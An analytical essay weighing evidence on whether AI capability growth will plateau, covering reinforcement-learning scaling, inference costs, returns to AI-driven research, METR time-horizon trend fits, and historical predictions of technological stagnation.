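Reinforcement learning used little compute at first. The OECD estimated that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold a year and would approach developers' total training compute in 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

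The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that if reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by only 9%. If it already uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had reached roughly equal compute for the two.

Ord also argues that the extra compute achieves little. OpenAI had published two charts of AIME scores for o1, its first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Giving o1 about 100 times as much compute to think with raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase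 in thinking compute.

Ord combines this with older estimates of how thinking time compares with pretraining, and concludes that an advance like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. An increase of that size from Grok 4's level would use five years' worth of the world's electricity. In October 2025 Ord thought there might be one more cheap tenfold increase.

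The likely cause is that reinforcement learning gives a model little information to learn from. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

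Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, which contain few data points. In one smaller experiment by other researchers, a better reinforcement-learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as a standard one. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it made up so little of the total cost.

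Progress since October 2025 supports Epoch AI's view. GPT-5, the newest model in Ord's comparison, had a time horizon of just over two hours. METR later measured at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Ord's arithmetic may still be right for the methods OpenAI used in 2024 and 2025, but developers have since enlarged pretraining and had time to find better methods and a wider range of problems.

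Even so, progress could plausibly slow in this way. The leading score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reinforcement learning for reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. If reinforcement learning stopped producing gains and nothing replaced it, progress might fall back towards the slower rate, which would be a marked slowdown but not a plateau.

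### The cost of thinking longer

A model that thinks for longer costs more every time someone uses it. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning let a model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of the improvement came from those extra tokens. If further progress depended on ever longer answers, customers might eventually refuse to pay for it.

So far, falling prices have largely solved this problem. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a model that costs 30 times too much becomes affordable in 16 months. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

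The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about threefold on another. In February 2026 Epoch AI's rough estimate was five- to tenfold. The saving comes partly from better chips and more efficient software, and partly from models that need fewer tokens. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from that December.

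These figures probably overstate the ability of the cheaper models. Many of them are trained by distillation, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability warrants. There may also be a size below which no model can be a competent agent. A falling price for an existing ability is weak evidence about the frontier, since the price of scoring 75% could keep falling for years without any model reaching 80%.

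### Whether language models can reason flexibly

Some critics think language models are limited by their design. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that these models mostly interpolate, meaning that they blend patterns from their training data. On their view, this works for questions similar to ones people have already answered but fails for new ones. If they are right, more data and compute would widen the range of familiar questions without producing flexible reasoning, and progress would stop somewhere near the limits of what people have written.

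LeCun has also argued that errors compound. If each token has a chance *e* of taking an answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. This follows only if the model never recovers from a mistake. Reasoning models often detect an error and backtrack, and coding agents find failures by running their programs. Their success on tasks that take people many hours would be hard to explain if they couldn't recover from errors.

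An OECD review in late 2025 found more mixed evidence on interpolation. Some studies found that models form abstract concepts and combine them in new ways, while others found that models still failed at systematic reasoning once the problems differed enough from their training data.

The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence that language models can get beyond what people already know. In October, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of a basic logic problem. Many other results had relied on the conjecture. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of its refutation without human input. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected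 2, as Andreas Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*. A system that only blended existing texts would be more likely to repeat the experts' expectations than to overturn them.

A narrower version of the criticism still holds. Models can clearly reason flexibly in mathematics, but this ability may not carry over to work where success is hard to define. Proofs are among the easiest things to check, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six leading models, including the top two on Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard it expects of employees.

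### When AI research can sustain itself

Diminishing returns would matter less if recursive self-improvement kept progress going. This self-improvement could speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly research gets harder.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* studies this with the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for progress in algorithms, which comes from the economics of growth. If *S* is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a system gets from each unit of compute, and *R* is research effort, then

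(1/*S*) d*S*/d*t* = θ *S*<sup>−β</sup> *R*<sup>λ</sup>.

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant. As before, λ reflects how much extra effort helps and β how much harder improvements become to find. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *c*. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so *R* = *cS*. Substituting this in makes the growth rate proportional to

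*S*<sup>λ−β</sup>.

Economists call the ratio *r* = λ/β the returns to research effort. Each doubling of research effort eventually produces *r* doublings of software efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself only if *r* is greater than 1, because each improvement then speeds up the next one.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and β is 1. If *r* is exactly 1, a thousandfold improvement takes five years. If *r* is 1.2, it takes just under three years, and each doubling is faster than the one before. If *r* is 0.83, it takes nine years. When *r* is below 1, progress therefore slows gradually, and efficiency keeps rising for a long time.

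Epoch AI has estimated *r* for several fields. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill added estimates for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Field | Estimate of *r* | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 | detailed records of tests and improvements |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software | medians above 1, with wide ranges | numbers of researchers and average progress |
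| Language models, by papers published | central estimate above 1, with a very wide range | numbers of papers and average progress |
| Language models, by OpenAI's staff and compute | about 0.96 | growth rates from 2022 to 2025 |
| The whole US economy | 0.32, or 0.25 in a replication | research effort and productivity |

These numbers are too rough to show reliably whether the true values are above or below 1. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, where the data are best. For most of the other kinds of software, it had only one average rate of progress. Counting papers leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose work OpenAI used.

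The estimate of 0.32 for the US economy comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It implies that doubling productivity takes almost nine times as much research effort. In one of the paper's best-known examples, keeping up the regular doubling in computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chips kept improving at about the same rate for decades because companies kept adding researchers. Progress slows as ideas get harder to find only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate, and AI could make research effort grow very fast.

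### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

AI researchers still need chips for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what makes AI research productive, and human or AI labour for the other third. If labour grows but compute does not, the effective value of *r* falls to a third of its original value. The estimate of 0.96 becomes 0.32, and all their other central estimates drop below 1.

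*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses two models to estimate how easily researchers can replace chips, and one assumption about the size of experiments reverses the conclusion. In the first model, researchers and chips replace each other fairly easily, so AI researchers could keep progress accelerating without more chips. The second model accounts for frontier experiments growing along with the AI models. It leaves almost no scope for substitution, so a million extra AI researchers would achieve little without more compute.

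The field's history partly supports their second model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of *r* come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so they may credit software with gains that needed more hardware. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is much better than its predecessors at large scale but only slightly better at small scale, so researchers limited to small experiments might have passed over it.

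However, researchers could get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and some improvements need no experiments. The world's stock of AI chips is also still growing, so the assumption of fixed compute is too strict. A self-sustaining acceleration from software alone looks doubtful on present evidence. It is more plausible that AI research will offset part of a slowdown in compute growth, which could be enough to prevent a plateau.

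### How much AI already speeds up research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 with a call for the option to pause, provides some of the most detailed evidence. It reports that in May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

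Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it, which Anthropic also thinks is too high. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In one randomised trial that the OECD describes, experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, but the tendency to overestimate may persist.

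Research also speeds up by less than the headline figures for faster coding. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the work would go only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, as people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a similar limit into its model by allowing for some research tasks that only humans can do.

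Critics focus on this gap between coding and research. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that the figures on code show a helpful technology, not "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, called recursive self-improvement a "hype train". Anthropic released the figures only days after confidentially filing to go public, so it had a commercial reason to sound impressive.

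The objection to the coding figures is fair, but Anthropic also measured other parts of research. It asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, AI agents designed their own experiments on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

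Choosing what to do next is the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked models to suggest a better step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic accepts that more compute and data might never produce this kind of judgement, in which case progress could stall until someone had a new idea. It considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off yet.

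If AI is making research several times faster, models should eventually improve faster too. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describe conflicting evidence on whether this is happening in a 2026 article on the blog Noahpinion. Anthropic's own measurements suggested that capabilities had begun to rise more steeply with the Mythos models, but as of August Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration. Both findings could be compatible with a large contribution from AI, because just keeping progress steady may take far more research effort than before, as it has with computer chips.

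## Whether trend data can show a plateau coming

The evidence on chips, data and research effort is consistent with either a slowdown or more rapid progress. Another approach is to ignore the causes and check whether measured capabilities have started to level off. Researchers have tried this with METR's time horizons and reached opposite conclusions from much the same data.

METR fits an exponential curve, in which the horizon grows by the same factor in every equal period. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the doubling time stayed at 196 days when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks. The alternative is an S-shaped logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential, climbs fastest at its inflection point, and then flattens towards a ceiling.

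### The case for a logistic curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth was already over.

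Much of the disagreement comes from how each group weights errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. On their measure, predicting 8 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon adds 16 to the total, while a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds about 188. The few strongest models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and data from the first five years hardly affect it. Horizons had risen in roughly a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, which a logistic curve can match because its middle is also nearly straight.

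The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues accept that this comparison is unfair, because METR did not fit its curve to minimise mean squared error. The logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential.

Their second model splits ability into two parts:

horizon = γ<sub>1</sub> × *B* × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × *R*).

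*B* is the ability of the base model, and *R* is the contribution of reasoning training, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> set their weights. In the fitted model, *B* passed its inflection point in November 2024 and *R* was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The apparent exponential would then be two S-curves, with gains from reasoning replacing those from base models as base models levelled off. The fitted model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

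Ge and colleagues also prove a more general result about the product of *k* logistic curves whose inflection points come one after another. The product at first grows at *k* times the rate of a single curve. Its growth rate drops by about the rate of one curve each time a curve passes its inflection point, and the product levels off after the last. If AI progress works this way, steady growth so far has depended on a supply of new breakthroughs, which might run out.

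The conference version has a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in its abstract Ge and colleagues say they are not offering a "rigorous forecast". Their stated aim is to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. In the February version, they call continued exponential improvement plausible and present their own model as an alternative, not a "definitive rebuttal".

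### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

The equation for a logistic curve is

*y* = *K* / (1 + e<sup>−*r*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>),

where *K* is the ceiling, *t*<sub>0</sub> the date of the inflection point and *r* the early growth rate. Long before *t*<sub>0</sub>, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so

*y* ≈ *K*e<sup>−*rt*<sub>0</sub></sup> × e<sup>*rt*</sup>.

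Well before its inflection point, a logistic curve is almost exponential. Early data can be used to estimate the growth rate *r* and the product *K*e<sup>−*rt*<sub>0</sub></sup>, but not the ceiling *K* and the inflection date *t*<sub>0</sub> separately. A ceiling ten times higher produces the same early curve if the inflection point comes ln(10)/*r* later. When the horizon doubles every four months, that delay is only about 13 months.

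Suppose the horizon is about 25 hours in November 2026 and has been doubling every four months. One possible ceiling is 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and another is 10,000 hours, about five working years.

| Date | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| November 2026 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 25 |
| November 2027 | 167 | 196 | 200 |
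| November 2028 | 615 | 1,379 | 1,600 |
| November 2029 | 928 | 5,614 | 12,800 |

The two logistic curves differ by about 2% today and will not differ by a factor of two until the autumn of 2028. In general, a logistic curve falls short of the matching exponential by the fraction *y*/*K*, where *y* is the current level and *K* is the ceiling. A model at 5% of the ceiling is therefore 5% below the exponential, far too small a gap for current tests to detect.

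METR rejects logistic fits partly for this reason, since small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. But the same problem limits what anyone can conclude from the exponential fit. A good fit shows that the horizon was not yet near a ceiling, but it is no evidence that the ceiling is far away in time. If the horizon doubles every four months, a logistic curve with a ceiling 40 times today's horizon would reach its inflection point in less than two years.

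### How the logistic forecast fared

Ge and colleagues' logistic curve does not have this problem because it places the inflection point in the past, which makes it easy to test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours.

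METR had already measured a model at about that level. In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, it added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. The paper's data ended with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and even the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

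The logistic curve also implies that doubling times should have lengthened after June 2025, but the central horizon estimates rose about fivefold in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. These results are hard to reconcile with an inflection point in June 2025.

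The two-part model did better, but still not well. Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about seven hours in July 2026, when growth was supposed to begin flattening. METR's central estimates had already passed seven hours in February, and in May it measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The events of 2026 do not refute the two-part model's conditional claim that exponential growth would end if breakthroughs stopped, but METR's chart cannot show whether another breakthrough is coming.

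### How precise the measurements are

METR usually runs an agent six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. People check suspicious successes for cheating. The human times are less certain. About four professionals typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead, for example because too few people succeeded.

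These problems affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

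ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one bias that could change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated growth in horizons would be too low.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. In Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's re-analysis, models needed little extra ability to get from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks, which would look like a burst of progress on METR's chart. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere past 30 hours, the horizon could flatten while models keep improving at the usual rate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern as current ones.

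They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures and rescaled the result, it matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. Ability on this scale rises by roughly equal amounts in equal periods, while the horizon in hours grows exponentially. Whether progress is accelerating or slowing can therefore depend on the scale. A plateau is more clear-cut, because if models stop improving, their scores stop rising on any scale.

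### When the tests are too easy

Percentage scores seem to plateau once a test is saturated, meaning that the best models nearly always pass it. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly become nine times better with each generation. Its score would rise from 10% to 50%, 90%, 98.8% and then 99.9%. The last two gains look small, although the odds improved by the same factor each time. METR introduced time horizons, which have no built-in maximum, partly to avoid this problem.

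Saturation can have the opposite effect on time horizons. Finding the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires tasks that are too hard for the model as well as tasks it can do. The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, there is little data to locate its limit, and a few extra successes can raise the estimate sharply. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the famous time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

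This problem had become severe by the time METR measured Opus 4.6. The estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. From May, METR warned that all measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

Noise on this scale can easily create a false slowdown. A line from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to the 27 hours of November gives a doubling time of almost eight months, which would suggest that progress had fallen back to its pace before 2024. Starting from the bottom of the February interval gives a little under four months, close to METR's own estimate, while starting from the top gives a falling time horizon. The two figures also come from different sets of tasks, so joining them is a mistake in any case.

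Something similar happened with Cotra's own forecasts. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought that was much too low because of Opus 4.6. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, although the harder tasks make a strict comparison impossible.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but having two professionals attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and some attempts would fail. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the human time needed for the same number of suitably long tasks doubles at the same rate. Once horizons reach a month, a single human attempt at such a task takes a month, and developers may have released a better model by then. This is a large part of why capabilities are getting harder to measure during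 the period when they are improving fastest.

### When progress is hard to score

Tests with automatic scoring can also hide slow progress elsewhere. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, but all three focus on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no outside tools, but cautions that the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

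Some of the new tasks in METR's November study require judgement. Besides failing to design useful tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness is not itself a sign of a plateau. Earlier METR work found similar exponential trends in several fields but very different horizons, so an ability can be far behind coding and still be improving about as quickly.

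In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that horizons are much shorter in real work than benchmarks suggest, and grow much more slowly. Naam compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

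The difference in level is believable, because office work depends on context and on other people far more than METR's tasks do, and METR's own agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Some of the requests in the company data may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. The difference in growth matters more for a plateau, but it rests on four months of data from one company, and Naam derives the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's capability index instead of measuring them. It is therefore weak evidence that progress has slowed, though it is a good reason to collect more data of this kind.

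Anthropic's internal data, by contrast, suggest that progress there has doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the baseline speed, so even the lower end is an acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the result.

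### What a real slowdown would look like

On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is *r*(1 − *y*/*K*), where *y* is the horizon and *K* is its ceiling. The rate has fallen by a tenth when the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and by half at the inflection point. The doubling time should therefore keep getting longer well before the horizon stops rising.

A slowdown would have to show up on a single set of tasks, including many that the best models still fail, to be convincing. It would also have to last through several releases from more than one developer, since one disappointing model may be the result of a failed training run. And it should appear in other measures, particularly on open-ended work and in companies' records of how they use AI. If only coding slowed, developers might have turned their attention to something else.

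Trend data can confirm a plateau fairly soon after it starts, but a mild slowdown could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the measurements are noisy enough that only a fourfold shortfall from the trend would persuade a careful reader. If horizons had been doubling every four months and then stopped rising, the shortfall would reach fourfold after eight months. If the doubling time instead lengthened to a year, reaching that shortfall would take twelve months, and if it lengthened only to six months, it would take two years.

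Even if the trend line clearly flattened, it would not show why. METR's chart covers public models, and METR warns that it does not include all of them. The chart would flatten whether developers had run out of ideas, paused training, or kept their best models private. Telling these cases apart would require access to developers' unreleased models and to records of what they were training.

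## How past predictions of technological stagnation turned out

A trend line can't show in advance where technical progress will stop, but the record of past predictions that it would end gives some idea of how often such warnings come true. The famous examples are a poor sample because writers collect them for being wrong. There is no evidence that anyone made the most famous prediction.

### Patents and physics

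Books of quotations credit the line "Everything that can be invented has been invented" to Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899. *A Patently False Patent Myth* (Sass, 1989) traces the line from a company's magazine advertisements to two collections of foolish predictions. The newer collection had copied it from the older one, which gave no source. In his report for 1899, Duell asked Congress to help inventors and showed that annual patents had risen from 435 in 1837 to 25,527. The line may come from an 1899 joke in *Punch*, a British comic magazine.

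An earlier patent commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, did write in 1843 that progress "seems to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end", but this was a rhetorical flourish about how fast inventions were arriving. Time magazine later repeated it as a sincere prediction. In the same report, Ellsworth asked for a bigger building and expected advances in telegraphs, railways, medicine and farming, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015) points out. He also helped Samuel Morse get $30,000 from Congress to test the telegraph, according to USPTO's *Henry L. Ellsworth*.

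The physicist Albert Michelson did predict a kind of stagnation. In an 1894 speech, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he warned that it is never safe to rule out new marvels, then said that physicists had probably established most of the "grand underlying principles" and that further advances would come mainly from applying them rigorously. In a 1903 book he was much less cautious, writing that the more important fundamental laws had all been discovered. According to *Michaelson quote*, a post on a physics mailing list, at least one edition of *Bartlett's Familiar Quotations* misdated the 1903 wording to 1894.

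By 1903 physicists had found X-rays, radioactivity, the electron and the first evidence for quantum theory. Relativity followed in 1905. Michelson expected discoveries to come from very precise measurement. He cited Neptune, which astronomers found through small irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and a new element that Lord Rayleigh found by weighing nitrogen carefully. He was right that precise measurement would lead to the next discoveries, but wrong to assume that small discrepancies would not overturn the known laws.

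The science writer John Horgan argued more broadly in *The End of Science* (1996) that scientists would never match discoveries such as evolution and relativity, and would not solve the biggest remaining mysteries, including how life began and how matter produces consciousness. In *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, Horgan (2026) says the book "wasn't gloomy enough". He has a better record than Stephen Hawking. According to Horgan (2025), in *The End of Physics?*, Hawking suggested in 1981 that physicists might have a complete theory by 1999, but they still don't have one.

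However, Horgan's prediction is hard to test, because someone has to decide which discoveries are big enough to count. It also covered only pure science, and Horgan admits he did not foresee ChatGPT. In February 2026 he doubted that AI would lead to genuine scientific breakthroughs. By the end of the year, AI systems had produced several in mathematics, though not the cures or the answers to cosmic mysteries that he had in mind.

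### Economists who predicted slow growth

In a December 1938 speech, the economist Alvin Hansen warned of "secular stagnation", a long-term condition of weak recoveries and persistent unemployment. He thought full employment required heavy investment, which had come from three sources: inventions, new territory and population growth. The United States was no longer expanding into new territory. Its population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s but was growing only half as fast in the 1930s, Hansen noted in the speech, which a Mexican journal reprinted as *Estancamiento secular* (2020). That left inventions, and he saw none large enough to absorb the necessary capital.

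The baby boom began within a decade, and the population grew by about 19 million in the 1940s. Hansen was also wrong about the technology of his own time. About as many Americans worked in 1941 as in 1929, with about the same amount of capital, but they produced at least a third more, according to Conversable Economist (2013). By the late 1960s unemployment had been below 5% for years. In *Secular stagnation*, Backhouse and Boianovsky counted how often the term "secular stagnation" appeared in journals and found that economists used it less and less after 1950.

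In *Economic impossibilities for our grandchildren?*, O'Rourke (2016) argues that Hansen's thesis made sense in its historical setting. Hansen said that new industries arrive in "gigantic leaps and bounds", sometimes with long gaps, and that nobody could assume the next one would come soon, but he never claimed that invention was over. He mistakenly inferred from weak investment that technology had stalled, when it was improving quickly.

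More recent pessimists have made more accurate predictions. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Tyler Cowen argued that the United States had used up its "low-hanging fruit", such as free land and the easy gains from sending more people to school. ITIF (2012), a technology think tank, contrasted Cowen's view with that of Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, who expected strong productivity growth. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), the economist Robert Gordon predicted that six "headwinds", including an ageing population, stagnating education and debt, would cut long-run growth to half or less of its historical rate of 1.9% a year.

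In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon (2014) explained that his forecast of slow growth did not depend on a further slowdown in innovation, because the slowdown had already happened. Many readers of his earlier work had thought he was predicting the end of innovation. Output per hour had grown 2.36% a year in the eight decades before 1972 and 1.59% a year since. Had the earlier rate continued, Americans would have produced over a third more per hour by 2013. The internet raised growth sharply between 1996 and 2004, but the effect did not last. Gordon forecast productivity growth of 1.3% a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007.

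That was a good forecast for more than a decade. US labour productivity grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Since 2022 it has grown about 2.4% a year, and it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Both figures are well above Gordon's forecast, but CSIS thinks there are too few data to credit AI. Total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses all its inputs, has grown little since a surge after the pandemic. Fortune (2026) notes that labour productivity also accelerated first in the computer boom of the 1990s.

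But Gordon's success is not a precedent for an AI plateau, because computers improved enormously during the decades of slow productivity growth he described. AI could likewise keep improving for years without much effect on economic growth.

### Funding collapses in AI

Discouraging reports about AI date back to at least the 1960s. In the 1950s and early 1960s, US government agencies funded research on machine translation, largely from Russian into English, and then asked a committee known as ALPAC to assess the results. Its 1966 report found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, with no immediate or predictable prospect of becoming useful.

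This was a fair description of the systems that existed. ALPAC also recommended research in computational linguistics and tools to help human translators, but most American funding for machine translation stopped for over a decade. By the early 1970s the US Air Force was nevertheless using a program called Systran for rough translations from Russian, and the European Commission adopted it a few years later. Machines could not translate general text fluently until the 2010s. ALPAC was right about the next few years but too pessimistic about rough translation, and it could not have judged methods that had not been invented.

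The British mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar verdict on AI as a whole in 1973. His main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". To look 10 steps ahead, a program that considers 10 options at each step has to examine 10 billion sequences, and to look 20 steps ahead it has to examine 10 billion times as many. Programs that solved toy problems by searching would therefore fail on real ones, and faster computers would barely help.

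The arithmetic is correct, and it still rules out exhaustive search in most real problems. Researchers got around this limit by training networks to recognise which options were worth examining, as in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Lighthill identified a real limit of the leading method but underestimated the chance that researchers would find another method. In the meantime, Britain cut its support for AI research to a few universities, and the US defence research agency DARPA also reduced its funding. This was the first AI winter, a period when money and interest in the field collapsed.

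The second came in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?* recounts that Horgan, early in his career, edited a magazine article by Frederick Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist who expected AI to soon take over the work of doctors, lawyers and financial specialists. Companies found the rules expensive to maintain, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. The technology worked as well as it had before, but it had fallen short of its promoters' claims.

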